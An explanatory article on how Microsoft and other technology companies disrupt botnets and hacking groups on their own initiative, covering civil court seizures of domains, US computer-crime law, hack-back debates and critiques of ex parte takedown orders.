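# Technology companies as independent cyber defenders

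## What does it mean for a company to defend networks on its own judgment?

An independent cyber defender is a private company that finds hacking operations, decides which of them to act against, and disrupts them without waiting for a government to tell it to. Most such companies earn their money from operating systems, cloud computing, internet connections or security software. Microsoft is the best-documented example, largely because it publishes a list of its own cases. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* describes the company's unit of that name as an international team of technical, legal and business experts that has fought cybercrime since 2008 through civil lawsuits, technical measures and referrals to police.

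Microsoft has acted against threats it picked itself, both by changing its own product and by seizing other people's property with a court's permission. Hours before Russian tanks crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, its threat researchers found FoxBlade, new malware that could wipe the data from government and bank computers. Microsoft quickly updated its virus detection to block the code, as Pell (2022) recounts in *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict*. The update worked on machines whose owners already used Microsoft's software and expected it to stop viruses. In September 2025, Microsoft seized 338 websites that supported RaccoonO365, a subscription service that sold kits for stealing Microsoft 365 passwords. Because the websites belonged to other people, Microsoft had no right to take them until a federal court in New York granted it an order (Microsoft, 2025).

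### How a botnet works and where defenders can cut it

Many of the unit's cases concern botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. Computers are typically infected through a malicious email, a tampered download or an unpatched software flaw. The malware then contacts a command-and-control server, a machine that sends it instructions to send spam, record keystrokes or install ransomware. To find the server, the malware usually looks up a domain, a name such as example.com, which the internet's directory system translates into the server's numerical address. The criminal registers the domain for a fee and often rents the server from a hosting provider, a company that runs computers and websites for paying customers.

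Millions of infected computers may therefore depend on a handful of names and addresses, and a defender who gains control of a domain can point it at a server they run, called a sinkhole. The infected computers keep connecting but get no orders, though the malware stays on each machine until somebody removes it. Each connection reveals the computer's internet address, so the defender can tell internet providers which customers need help. After the unit's 2012 action against the Nitol botnet, 16 days of blocking stopped more than 609 million connections from over 7.6 million addresses, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Addresses are a rough guide to the number of computers, because a laptop that moves between home and work shows up twice and a whole office can share one address.

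Botnet designers plan for the loss of their domains and servers. Some malware carries a domain generation algorithm, a formula that keeps producing new domain names, so that the operator can regain control by registering any one of them. Defenders respond by analyzing the malware, running the formula ahead of time and blocking the names before the operator can register them. In its 2022 case against ZLoader, a botnet that delivered ransomware, Microsoft seized 65 command-and-control domains and 319 more that the algorithm had generated. In 2020, it predicted and blocked over six million domains for the Necurs botnet. Other designers stopped using a central server. The computers in the GameOver Zeus botnet passed instructions among themselves, which left defenders no single machine to seize. Breaking up the botnet in 2014 took a joint operation by police forces, security firms and internet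 providers.

### Whose machine, and whose permission

What a company may lawfully do depends mostly on whose computers it acts on. The main options range from protecting its own computers to breaking into foreign ones on a government's behalf.

| Action | Who chooses the target | Whose property it touches | Legal authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting one's own network | The company | Its own | Ownership |
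| Patching or blocking through one's own products | The company | Customers' machines that run its software | The customer's agreement to the software's terms |
| Closing accounts | The company | Its own service, which the account holder was using | The terms of service |
| Seizing outside infrastructure | The company; a judge can refuse | Domains and servers that criminals use and other firms often own | A court order in the company's own lawsuit |
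| Hack-back | The company | The attacker's machines, or a bystander's that the attacker has hijacked | US federal law offers none |
| Government-directed operation | The company may propose; officials must approve | Systems that foreign criminals use | A government contract and the agency's own legal powers |

A company that blocks threats through its product reaches much further than one that guards only its own network, because a single detection rule goes out to every customer. The law treats the two much alike, since the customers chose the software. But customers agree to protection in general and let the vendor decide what counts as a threat.

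The Fox Tempest case shows the limit of what a company can do through control of its own services. Fox Tempest sold criminals a way to put valid digital signatures on malware, which let it get past defences because computers treat signed software as coming from a verified publisher. The group had been abusing Microsoft's own signing service. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the company first disabled fraudulent accounts, revoked certificates and tightened its protections. The operators kept adapting, and in February 2026 they moved to virtual machines at outside hosting companies, where Microsoft's terms of service had no force. By May the company had gone to court and seized the group's core infrastructure. It also saw the operators try to move their customers to a different code-signing service, whose provider would presumably have to start its own effort to remove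 them.

Before suing, a company can send a copyright notice. Richard Boscovich, the former federal prosecutor who leads the unit's litigation strategy, described this method in an interview with Microsoft. Malware often uses Microsoft's programming interfaces, the ready-made functions through which one program calls on another, and Microsoft's terms restrict their use. The unit therefore sends the hosting provider the same kind of takedown notice that film studios send about pirated movies, and heavy penalties under the US statute give the provider a strong reason to comply at once. No judge reviews the notice first, and providers abroad can ignore it. Boscovich credits the idea to *Google v. Oracle*, which he reads as a ruling that copyright covers such interfaces. His reading goes further than the Supreme Court did in 2021, when it assumed the point for the sake of argument and decided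 the case on fair use.

In a civil seizure, a company takes over domains or servers under a court order won in its own lawsuit, so a judge has to approve the takeover. The order is often *ex parte*, meaning the court hears only the company, because operators who got notice would, as Boscovich puts it, just move everything off the domain. The judge can reject a target, but the company alone chooses which targets to bring to court.

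### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

A US company that breaks into a criminal's server without a court order or the owner's consent risks committing a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act also forbids knowingly transmitting a program, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorization. It defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which is broad enough to cover switching off a criminal's server. The Act applies to computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, interpret the Act as covering essentially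 any device connected to the internet.

A first offence of intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes certain harms, including losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. An operation against a botnet could damage ten computers almost immediately. Victims can also sue in many cases, so a company could still face a lawsuit if prosecutors decline to charge it.

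Nothing in the Act excuses a victim who strikes back. Its one exemption for investigators covers lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and Cooper and colleagues think a court is unlikely to apply it to a company acting without government direction. Mondaq's *License To Hack* gives examples of what the law has prohibited: flooding an attacker's servers with traffic, planting retaliatory malware, and secretly entering the attacker's systems. Most US states have their own hacking laws, as do Britain, Germany and China, so a multinational would still face legal risk even if federal law changed.

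Supporters of hack-back have tried to change the rule. They point to the scale of the theft, which by around 2014 they estimated was costing the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2017, would have given companies a defence against prosecution for some measures, but officials at the National Security Agency and the Justice Department were sceptical. Opponents mainly worry about mistakes. Attackers route their operations through hijacked machines, so the server that a company knocks out may belong to a clinic or a small business. Opponents also warn that a state-backed attacker may retaliate, and they doubt that private strikes would achieve much against groups that have already survived coordinated police takedowns.

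Some defensive techniques come close to intruding on other people's computers. A sinkhole receives connections from infected machines but never enters them, and Cooper and colleagues list it among the passive methods. They find beacons harder to classify. A beacon is code hidden in a file that reports its location after the file is stolen. The defender plants it on its own network, but the code runs on somebody else's, possibly a bystander's. Advocates reply that the thief consented by taking the file. Repairing infected computers remotely raises a similar problem. A defender who has captured a botnet's controls might be able to order every infected computer to delete the malware, but that would alter machines whose owners never agreed to it, which is at least risky under the Act's wording.

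Since August 2026 the US government has offered a way around the ban to companies that let federal officials make the final decision. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, orders a programme in which vetted US companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups once officials have approved each operation in writing. Participants may still do other lawful defensive work on their own. The programme appears to rely on the Act's exemption for agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether that exemption protects private contractors.

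### Why companies hold the capability

Governments have police powers, intelligence agencies and military hackers, but companies own the systems under attack. Pell cites the researcher Nick Beecroft, who interviewed people at Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and BAE Systems, along with a Ukrainian official, about the defence of Ukraine. Beecroft concluded that only private firms that owned, operated and understood the most widely used digital services could deliver defence at scale. Most of his interviewees worked for such firms and had reason to rate their own part highly, but the point about ownership doesn't depend on their word, because a government that wants to change how Windows behaves has to ask Microsoft.

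Ownership also gives the companies a view that few agencies can match. Their security products and cloud services send back telemetry, which is technical data about activity on customers' machines. In 2022 Microsoft said it received 24 trillion such signals a day. A company that supplies victims in two countries might recognize a campaign where each country's police see only one odd break-in. US officials have also turned to Microsoft for this kind of overview. Brad Smith, the company's president, complained in 2021 that federal employees had asked Microsoft for information that other agencies held, because it was easier to get from Microsoft.

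A company can also act quickly. Antivirus software recognizes malware by signatures, which are patterns that identify particular code. Microsoft says that several times during the war it wrote new signatures within hours and sent them to devices across Ukraine and beyond. Borders also slow a company less than they slow police. Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit* (2019) notes that jurisdiction can constrain police authority, and lists staff in 20 countries. The company still needs local help wherever an American court order has no force, and its operation against Necurs involved coordination across 35 countries.

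The US government has meanwhile cut back its civilian cyber defence. Cooper and colleagues report that by March 2026 the Trump administration had cut the workforce of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber agency, by about a third and civilian defensive budgets by roughly $1.2 billion, while securing $1 billion for offensive operations.

In its 2019 overview, Microsoft also gave the unit a commercial purpose, to protect customers and promote trust in Microsoft. This purpose often coincides with the public interest, but it probably also affects which cases the unit chooses. The criminal service RaccoonO365, for example, imitated Microsoft's sign-in pages and stole Microsoft passwords. Microsoft would have less reason to sue a service that didn't target its customers.

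Several other organizations recur in these operations:

- Cloudflare, whose network carries and shields traffic for many websites, helped to dismantle RaccoonO365's infrastructure.
- ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, joined the actions against ZLoader and, in 2025, against the password-stealing malware Lumma.
- Lumen, a US telecommunications carrier, worked on both cases, on ZLoader through its research team Black Lotus Labs.
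- Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, contributed its Unit 42 researchers to the ZLoader case.
- Symantec, another security company, was Microsoft's partner in the 2013 action against Bamital, a botnet that hijacked search results; Microsoft filed the lawsuit.
- Google and Amazon run large clouds and, like Microsoft, used them to support Ukraine.
- The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, received intelligence from the Nitol operation to pass on to those who could help victims.

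### Independent, but in constant contact with governments

None of these firms works alone. When Microsoft found FoxBlade, it contacted Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser for cyber, who helped it share details of the code with other countries. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, CrowdStrike, Mandiant, Verizon and others were among the first private partners of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US government initiative. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that companies share cyber intelligence through it. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says that in this exchange industry shares technical insight and government brings visibility. Smith has called Microsoft "a company and not a government or a country" and said it can succeed only by coordinating closely with states.

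A company can share everything it knows and still be independent, as long as it decides what to do. International law enforcement led the 2021 operation against the Emotet botnet, and Microsoft supplied intelligence and technical analysis that helped police find and seize the servers. A year later, Microsoft brought the case against ZLoader, took the domains and referred what it had found to police. Microsoft shared information with police both times, but it was an independent defender only against ZLoader. Some operations combine the two arrangements. In 2024 Microsoft won a court order for 66 domains belonging to Star Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. It coordinated with the Justice Department, and together they disabled more than 100 sites.

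The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from some liability when they share threat data with the government or one another, but Congress has let it lapse more than once and had been renewing it for short periods. When Cooper and Chertoff wrote in September 2026, another extension, to 11 December, was expected. Susan Landau, whom Pell also cites, warns governments against co-opting private customer data for other purposes, since that would undermine the companies' first job of protecting those customers.

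A company's choice of target matters more when the hackers work for a state. Microsoft first used its methods against such a group in 2016, when the Russian hackers it calls Forest Blizzard were targeting the US election system. Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit* (2021) describes how the company obtained a court order and redirected domains that imitated its own to a sinkhole in its Azure cloud. Its Digital Crimes Unit has since acted against groups that it links to China, Iran and North Korea, each time by asking an American court for control of their domains.

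## How does a company take over criminal servers through a civil court?

Microsoft worked out its method in February 2010, in a case against Waledac, a botnet that could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. It asked a federal court in Virginia to take away the botnet's domains before the operators heard of the lawsuit. The operators could have ignored a letter telling them to stop. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, has a procedure for disputed domains, but that procedure would have given the operators time to register new ones and update their malware. In *Civil Cyberconflict*, the business-law professor Janine Hiller (2015) follows the method through Waledac and the seven botnet cases that Microsoft brought over the next three years.

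### From the first map to the final judgment

Before it sues, the company has to learn which domains and servers the operators depend on. The Waledac botnet had several layers. Infected home computers sent the spam, other infected machines relayed instructions to them, and other servers hid the main command servers. The operators kept changing the addresses behind their domains, so anyone chasing individual machines would have fallen behind. But the layers were connected through 277 domains, and without them the operators couldn't give orders. In *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) explain that the company needs a comprehensive view of the infrastructure to have a reasonable chance of disrupting it meaningfully. Amy Hogan-Burney, a former head of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and Gabe Ramsey, a technology litigator, are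 defending the method against its critics.

Microsoft didn't know who ran Waledac. American courts let a plaintiff sue people it can't yet identify under the name "John Doe", so Microsoft sued 27 John Does as the registered owners of the domains. The list included extra Does to protect the rights of innocent owners whose domains the criminals might have hijacked. The court also needs authority over the defendants, who may live abroad. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that it had this authority partly because the unnamed defendants had distributed malware in New York and infected devices there.

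The company then asks for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts for days or weeks. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to grant one *ex parte*, without notifying the other side, if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could respond. The company's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court shouldn't require it. Microsoft argued that Waledac's operators, if warned, would move their servers and destroy evidence. It relied on a 1979 ruling for the fashion house Louis Vuitton, in which an appeals court accepted secrecy because the defendant could otherwise have got rid of physical evidence. It also cited a 2009 case in which the Federal Trade Commission secretly obtained an order against an internet provider that hosted criminals. The judge gave Microsoft 14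 days to shut the botnet down.

The companies that carry out the order have usually done nothing wrong. A registrar sells domain names, while a registry keeps the master list for a whole ending such as .com. VeriSign, the registry for .com, was within the Virginia court's jurisdiction. The judge ordered it to lock the Waledac domains so that nobody could change them, and to remove them from the list that tells other computers where to find them. Courts can also give orders to registrars. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) describes an order against domains that used lookalike characters to pass for legitimate ones. The court told the registrars to put the domains on "client hold", a status that stops a domain from working, and to prevent anyone from transferring them. Operators in a country that ignores American judges can still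 lose their domains, because the registry obeys the order.

A year after Waledac, in a case against another spam botnet called Rustock, a judge in Washington state asked what entitled a court to give orders to companies that nobody had sued. Microsoft pointed to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. Courts had already used the Act to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. The argument succeeded, and the Act has become a standard part of these cases. The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2020) lists it with Rule 65 and the federal trademark statute.

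An American judge can only ask hosts in other countries for help. In 2013 Microsoft sued the operators of ZeroAccess, a botnet controlled from 18 servers in Latvia, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany. The judge asked the foreign hosts to disconnect the servers and ordered 45 US internet providers to block traffic to and from the servers' addresses. When the operators tried to move to new addresses, Europol and German police tracked them down. In 2026 Microsoft also took the RedVDS case to a British court, its first major legal action outside the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*.

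Once the registry has acted, Microsoft can point the domains at its sinkhole. The judge in the 2012 case against the Zeus botnet, which stole banking passwords, limited this power. Microsoft could inspect the redirected traffic only to identify the domain names, not to read the content. The order also said that the registries would be paid their normal rates for technical help, and it required everyone to interfere as little as possible with normal service.

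The defendants learn of the case only at this stage. Microsoft had the Waledac domains offline within 48 hours and served the Chinese registrants within another 24. It sent papers through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Convention, emailed every address in the registration records, and put the pleadings on a public website, with Chinese translations. The operators didn't answer, though somebody using Russian internet addresses probed the website. One innocent owner, Stephen Paluck, came forward and said that he had handed control of debtbgonesite.com to someone else and didn't know that a botnet was using it. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. It also dropped a domain business from the suit after confirming that the business had shut off the domains in question.

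Microsoft meanwhile uses subpoenas to look for the people behind the aliases. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that this takes many months in every case and mostly yields email and messaging accounts, to which the company sends further notices. Sometimes the subpoenas lead to a name. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), the case against the Bamital botnet, which hijacked search results, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia entered a judgment against a man Microsoft had by then identified.

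If nobody answers, the judge can enter a default judgment, which decides the case for the company, and a permanent injunction, which forbids the conduct indefinitely. The Waledac judgment permanently transferred 276 domains to Microsoft. The court thought Microsoft "a natural candidate" to hold them because it would pay the renewal fees, had the skill to keep the botnet out and had no financial interest in the names. A final judgment can take more than a year. Microsoft sued the North Korean hacking group Thallium in December 2019, and a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment in November 2020. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted it the following April, after nobody objected. It permanently bars the group from sending malware to Microsoft and its customers. North Korean hackers are unlikely to obey, but registries and hosts in the United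 States have to take the court's orders seriously.

The opening stages now move quickly. According to the docket in *Amadey-StealC* (2026), Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in Miami against the operators of two malware tools on 10 June 2026 and obtained a restraining order the next day. It published the case on 24 June, and the court granted a preliminary injunction on 7 July. The judge let Microsoft serve the five John Doe defendants entirely electronically, including through a web page that gives them 21 days to respond.

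### What the judge has to find

A preliminary injunction keeps the domains out of the operators' hands until the case ends. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (2021), by Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti, lists the four factors that federal courts generally consider before granting one: whether the company would suffer irreparable harm without it, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to the other side, how likely the company is to win, and the public interest. Lubin and Marinotti, who teach law at Indiana University, doubt that a judge who hears only one party can assess any of the four properly.

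To show that it will probably win, the company submits sworn statements from its investigators about what the malware does and which domains control it. In the Waledac case, the judge found Microsoft likely to succeed on five claims, including computer fraud and trespass. The evidence is often strong because an analyst can watch malware contact its server, but it is much harder to be sure that every domain on a long list serves only the criminals.

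Harm counts as irreparable when money couldn't make up for it later. Anonymous operators abroad won't pay damages, and Hiller observed in 2015 that Microsoft had evidently never collected any in its botnet cases. Microsoft also points to harm to its reputation. It received thousands of complaints from customers who blamed its software for the damage Waledac did to their computers, or believed the spam came from Microsoft. Google made a similar case against the operators of the Glupteba botnet. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google a TRO Against Operators of Malicious Botnet* reports that the judge found Google would suffer immediate, irreparable harm without a restraining order.

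On the balance of harms, Microsoft told the Waledac court that the domains had "no legitimate purpose", so nobody would lose anything lawful if they were taken offline. Paluck's domain showed that this claim can be wrong for a particular domain. The public interest is usually the easiest factor to argue, because a judge is unlikely to see any public benefit in the harms described in Microsoft's filings, which include emptied bank accounts, stolen identities and computers that can no longer receive security updates.

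### What each legal claim adds

Microsoft usually brings several claims together. If a judge rejects one, the others may still support the order, and some claims allow remedies or cover defendants that others don't.

| Claim | What the company alleges | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The operators entered its computers, or its customers', without authorization | Fits almost any malware, if the company can show a harm such as $5,000 in losses |
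| Electronic Communications Privacy Act | The malware intercepted messages | Covers email on Microsoft's servers and customers' machines |
| CAN-SPAM Act | The spam carried false sender details | Gives an email provider its own right to sue |
| Trademark (Lanham Act) | The criminals used its brands to deceive people | Allows surprise seizure of physical equipment and records |
| Copyright | The malware misuses its code | Protects the code itself; Microsoft used this claim against Trickbot in 2020 |
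| Trespass to chattels and conversion | The criminals interfered with its property or took it over | Needs no statute about computers |
| Unjust enrichment | The criminals profited from its software and systems | Supports a demand for those profits |
| Negligence | A domain provider failed to prevent obvious abuse | Reaches businesses that host criminals without joining in |
| Breach of contract | An account holder broke the terms of service | Reaches criminals who signed up as customers |
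| Racketeering (RICO) | Several people ran a criminal enterprise together | Joins people who did different jobs |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the natural starting point. It would make it a crime for Microsoft to break into a botnet's server, but it also lets Microsoft sue the person who runs the botnet. Older property claims cover what the Act does not. One of them, trespass to chattels, means interfering with someone's movable property, and courts had applied it to unwanted electronic intrusions before Microsoft used it against spam.

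The trademark claim made the Rustock seizure possible. Rustock's infected computers took orders from machines at fixed numerical addresses, so seizing domains wouldn't have stopped them. Microsoft had traced 96 of these command servers in the United States. The Lanham Act lets a court order the surprise seizure of counterfeit goods, the means of making them and the related records. Microsoft argued that the servers fell under this provision because the spammers had abused its trademarks. The judge agreed and let Microsoft's lawyers and experts accompany US marshals into the data centres to point out which machines to take. The judge also wrote on the order by hand that everyone must comply strictly with the statute, which suggests some awareness that this was far from the provision's usual use against goods such as fake handbags.

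A company can put pressure on intermediaries by suing them for negligence. In 2011 Microsoft sued a Czech company and an individual whose domain hosted parts of the Kelihos botnet, arguing that their registration agreements obliged them to prevent such use. The defendants settled and agreed to check the identities of people who obtained subdomains from them. The operator of 3322.org, the Chinese domain behind Nitol, also settled a negligence suit. He got his domain back in return for blocking the malicious subdomains and cooperating with China's computer emergency response team.

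A company can sue for breach of contract when the criminals are its customers. internetcases (2026) reports that Microsoft added this claim to its racketeering, computer-fraud and trademark claims against the Fox Tempest defendants because they allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts.

### Racketeering and the Amadey-StealC case

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, was a response to organized crime. It covers people who run, or conspire to run, an enterprise through a pattern of crimes. A plaintiff can therefore sue the whole group together, even if one member wrote the code and another moved the money. Microsoft first used RICO against a botnet in the Zeus case of 2012. The law suited that case well because the work was divided among many people. Those behind Zeus sold kits to other criminals for $700 to $15,000 and hired "money mules" in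 the United States to move what they stole. Microsoft used RICO again in 2023 against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Wins Takedown Court Order for Phony Account Seller* (2023) reports that the court found a likely violation.

In June 2026 Microsoft extended the claim to two separate malware products, Amadey and StealC. Amadey gets attackers into a computer, and StealC steals the passwords on it. Different criminals developed them, but Microsoft says that they relied on the same infrastructure. Its investigators used AI tools, including its own Copilot, to ask questions about the malware code in plain English, and say that this cut hours or days of analysis to minutes. The lawyers then alleged that Amadey and StealC were parts of a single conspiracy, so Microsoft could go after both in one lawsuit, along with people who had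 knowingly helped either.

The theory's weak point is that a conspiracy normally requires an agreement, and Microsoft itself says that the makers of such tools may never interact directly. Criminals who rent servers from the same host haven't necessarily agreed to anything with each other. Microsoft may have evidence of closer cooperation, but a defence lawyer would certainly dispute that there was an agreement, and the court issued the first orders before the defendants had notice and could contest the theory. If the theory holds up, companies could use it against a large part of the criminal market, because shared hosting and complementary tools are common there.

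The lawsuit was only part of the operation. Police forces under Europol had been investigating StealC while Microsoft tracked Amadey. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft shut down more than 200 domains and addresses through court orders, domain seizures and other measures. By the day of the announcement, Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut them off from the criminals. It had linked the two tools to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone, so many victims probably still needed help.

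### Acting on new servers without a new lawsuit

An injunction usually lists specific domains, and a criminal can register one that isn't listed. Storm-1152 reopened its marketplace at a new address in defiance of the court, and Microsoft needed a supplementary injunction before it could seize the new domain, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024). The second request was presumably easier because the court already knew the case, but the criminals could trade in the meantime. The Trickbot order was more flexible because it let Microsoft send hosting companies further requests as new addresses appeared.

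Against hackers who work for states, Microsoft has relied on a Court Monitor, who oversees the case while Microsoft moves against new infrastructure as it finds it. The arrangement suits opponents who have a government's money behind them and will keep rebuilding for years. Microsoft gives these periods in its list of cases:

| Group and state | Original action | Court Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
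| Strontium, Russia | August 2016 | Until March 2025 |
| Barium, China | October 2017 | Until November 2018 |
| Phosphorus, Iran | March 2019 | Continuing |
| Thallium, North Korea | December 2019 | Continuing |
| Nickel, China | December 2021 | Until June 2025 |

The Strontium case, against the group that Microsoft now calls Forest Blizzard, supported new seizures for more than eight years. Under this arrangement, Microsoft doesn't have to prove the whole case again each time the hackers buy a domain. But the original judge no longer examines each new target in a fresh lawsuit, so a lot depends on how carefully the monitor checks what Microsoft submits.

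Microsoft's Statutory Automated Disruption programme speeds up the removal of malicious domains and servers. It uses what Microsoft learns from a lawsuit to continue removals after the initial seizure. Microsoft has used the programme against the password stealer Lumma and against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that security professionals use to imitate attacks and that ransomware gangs have adopted. In the Cobalt Strike case, Microsoft uses it alongside a Court Monitor. The word "statutory" suggests that the programme sends hosts legal notices, like the copyright notices that Boscovich described, and doesn't need a judge for each removal.

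### What happens when the judge hears only one side

The worst failure came in June 2014, when Microsoft tried to stop two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, whose operators used names from No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. Such a service gives a customer a fixed name for a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. It lets home users reach their own machines from elsewhere, but also helps criminals keep control of infected ones. Microsoft asked the court for authority over 23 dynamic DNS domains without warning Vitalwerks, the company behind No-IP.

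Microsoft told the court that it would cut communications to subdomains "confirmed to be enabling malware", according to its brief as quoted in a reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security forum. It added that Vitalwerks "will suffer no harm", because the company had no known income from its free service. Nobody from Vitalwerks was in court to reply. The seizure, meant to stop an 18,000-node botnet, cut off nearly 5 million innocent subdomains, according to a count by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cited by Lubin and Marinotti.

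Hogan-Burney and Ramsey accept that users who had nothing to do with the case lost service, but call the outage brief and blame a faulty technical implementation. They say the remedy had worked in an earlier case, probably Nitol, in which Microsoft took over 3322.org, blocked its malicious subdomains and still let almost 35 million legitimate requests through. They also say they couldn't consult the provider, Vitalwerks, because it seemed to have become complicit with the criminals. Vitalwerks denied this. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, it described a strict abuse policy, filters and daily scans for malicious activity, and said Microsoft had affected millions of innocent users.

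The technical excuse doesn't really address the complaint about procedure. Vitalwerks knew how many customers used its domains and how much traffic they generated. At a hearing, it could have told the judge what might go wrong if another company suddenly took over the service. Microsoft's entry on the case describes the traffic it redirected but doesn't mention the outage.

Secrecy also harmed other defenders. Security researchers run their own sinkholes, which can look like any other botnet domain on a list. During the Zeus case in 2012, Microsoft took over some domains that researchers were already watching. A Dutch security firm complained that Microsoft had also disrupted criminal investigations and used information from a private mailing list without the writers' permission. Microsoft's lawyer replied that an *ex parte* order required telling as few people as possible. That explains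 the takeover of researchers' domains better than the alleged use of information without permission. In June 2013 Microsoft acted against more than 1,400 botnets that used the Citadel malware, and researchers complained that it had again taken over their sinkholes.

The Citadel order raised another difficulty, because it let Microsoft change settings on the victims' computers. Citadel blocked access to antivirus websites, so its victims couldn't easily remove it. The judge allowed Microsoft's server to send the infected machines instructions that stopped the malware's harmful activity and restored access to those sites. If a machine was still infected after two weeks, Microsoft could hold its browser on a warning page for 20 minutes and let the user visit only antivirus websites during that time. If the user did nothing, Microsoft could repeat the warning every five hours on one day each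 week. The order justified all this as consistent with the Windows licence, presumably because the licence allows updates.

A Swiss researcher objected that changing a computer's settings without its owner's knowledge is illegal in most countries. Hiller finds the objection weak because Microsoft had a court's approval and wasn't acting unilaterally. Her answer is persuasive for computers in the United States, but infected machines were all over the world, and an American judge can't waive another country's computer-crime law. The owners, who had done nothing wrong, also had no say before the judge approved the plan.

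### Are the safeguards strong enough?

Lubin and Marinotti argue that Microsoft uses temporary orders to achieve permanent results. A restraining order is meant to preserve the situation until trial, but a botnet case is practically over once the operators lose their domains, and they think Microsoft then has little interest in proving its case. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that many lawsuits end without a trial and that a default judgment is proper when defendants know about the case and don't appear. The Waledac, Bamital and Thallium judgments support their reply. A company can also want more from a case than the domains. Google said it sued over Glupteba to set a precedent, create legal liability for the operators and deter others.

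But when a company wins by default, no opponent has cross-examined its evidence. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say judges ask hard questions themselves, at hearings with witnesses and sworn expert evidence. They point out that federal judges also decide patent disputes about cancer drugs and nuclear physics. In most of those disputes, though, each side pays experts to attack the other's account. Judges do sometimes refuse part of what Microsoft requests. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted only part of the company's motion for default judgment and a permanent injunction, even though no defendant had won.

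Rule 65 requires the company to post a bond, which can cover the losses of people harmed by an order the court shouldn't have granted. In Microsoft's botnet cases the bonds ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, which Lubin and Marinotti call absurdly low. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that the amount should reflect the cost to the party under the order, and that infrastructure used only for crime has no lawful value. This assumes that Microsoft's list is correct, but the bond is there in case the list is wrong. Divided among the subdomains cut off in the No-IP case, even $250,000 would come to about five cents each.

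Before filing, Microsoft now checks its plans with governments and other companies, asks trusted researchers to confirm the targets, and works with the owners of hijacked websites. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey also say that judges limit their orders to infrastructure within their jurisdiction, set tight deadlines and require prompt reports. These steps should prevent many mistakes like those made with Zeus and Citadel. However, Microsoft chooses whom to consult, and an outsider such as Vitalwerks has no right to be consulted.

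Critics also worry about who is making public policy. Lubin and Marinotti complain that it is unclear why some botnets lead to private lawsuits and others to criminal investigations, and that Congress has less reason to design a better system while companies keep winning orders. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider it normal for a victim to sue the people who harm it, and describe cybercriminals as "strategic competitors" for Microsoft's customers. Hiller compares Microsoft to a "private attorney general", a plaintiff whose own lawsuit serves the public by enforcing the law. She notes that lawyers usually associate that role with consumers or environmentalists suing a large corporation, and that few other companies have as much at stake as Microsoft. The Bamital botnet, for example, was costing it millions of dollars in advertising revenue.

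Some proposed reforms would add scrutiny to these cases, while others would make them faster and less expensive. Lubin and Marinotti want judges to consider factors specific to botnets, such as the results of earlier takedowns and the risk to innocent third parties. They would let courts appoint independent experts, as the US foreign-intelligence court can, and would at least give hosting companies a chance to speak for their customers. Sezaneh Seymour worries more about delay and expense. In *Civil Takedowns*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she argues that courts are improvising and that only a few rich companies can afford to bring these cases. She proposes standard affidavits, a specialized court and a lower standard of evidence for quick, reversible measures than for permanent ones.

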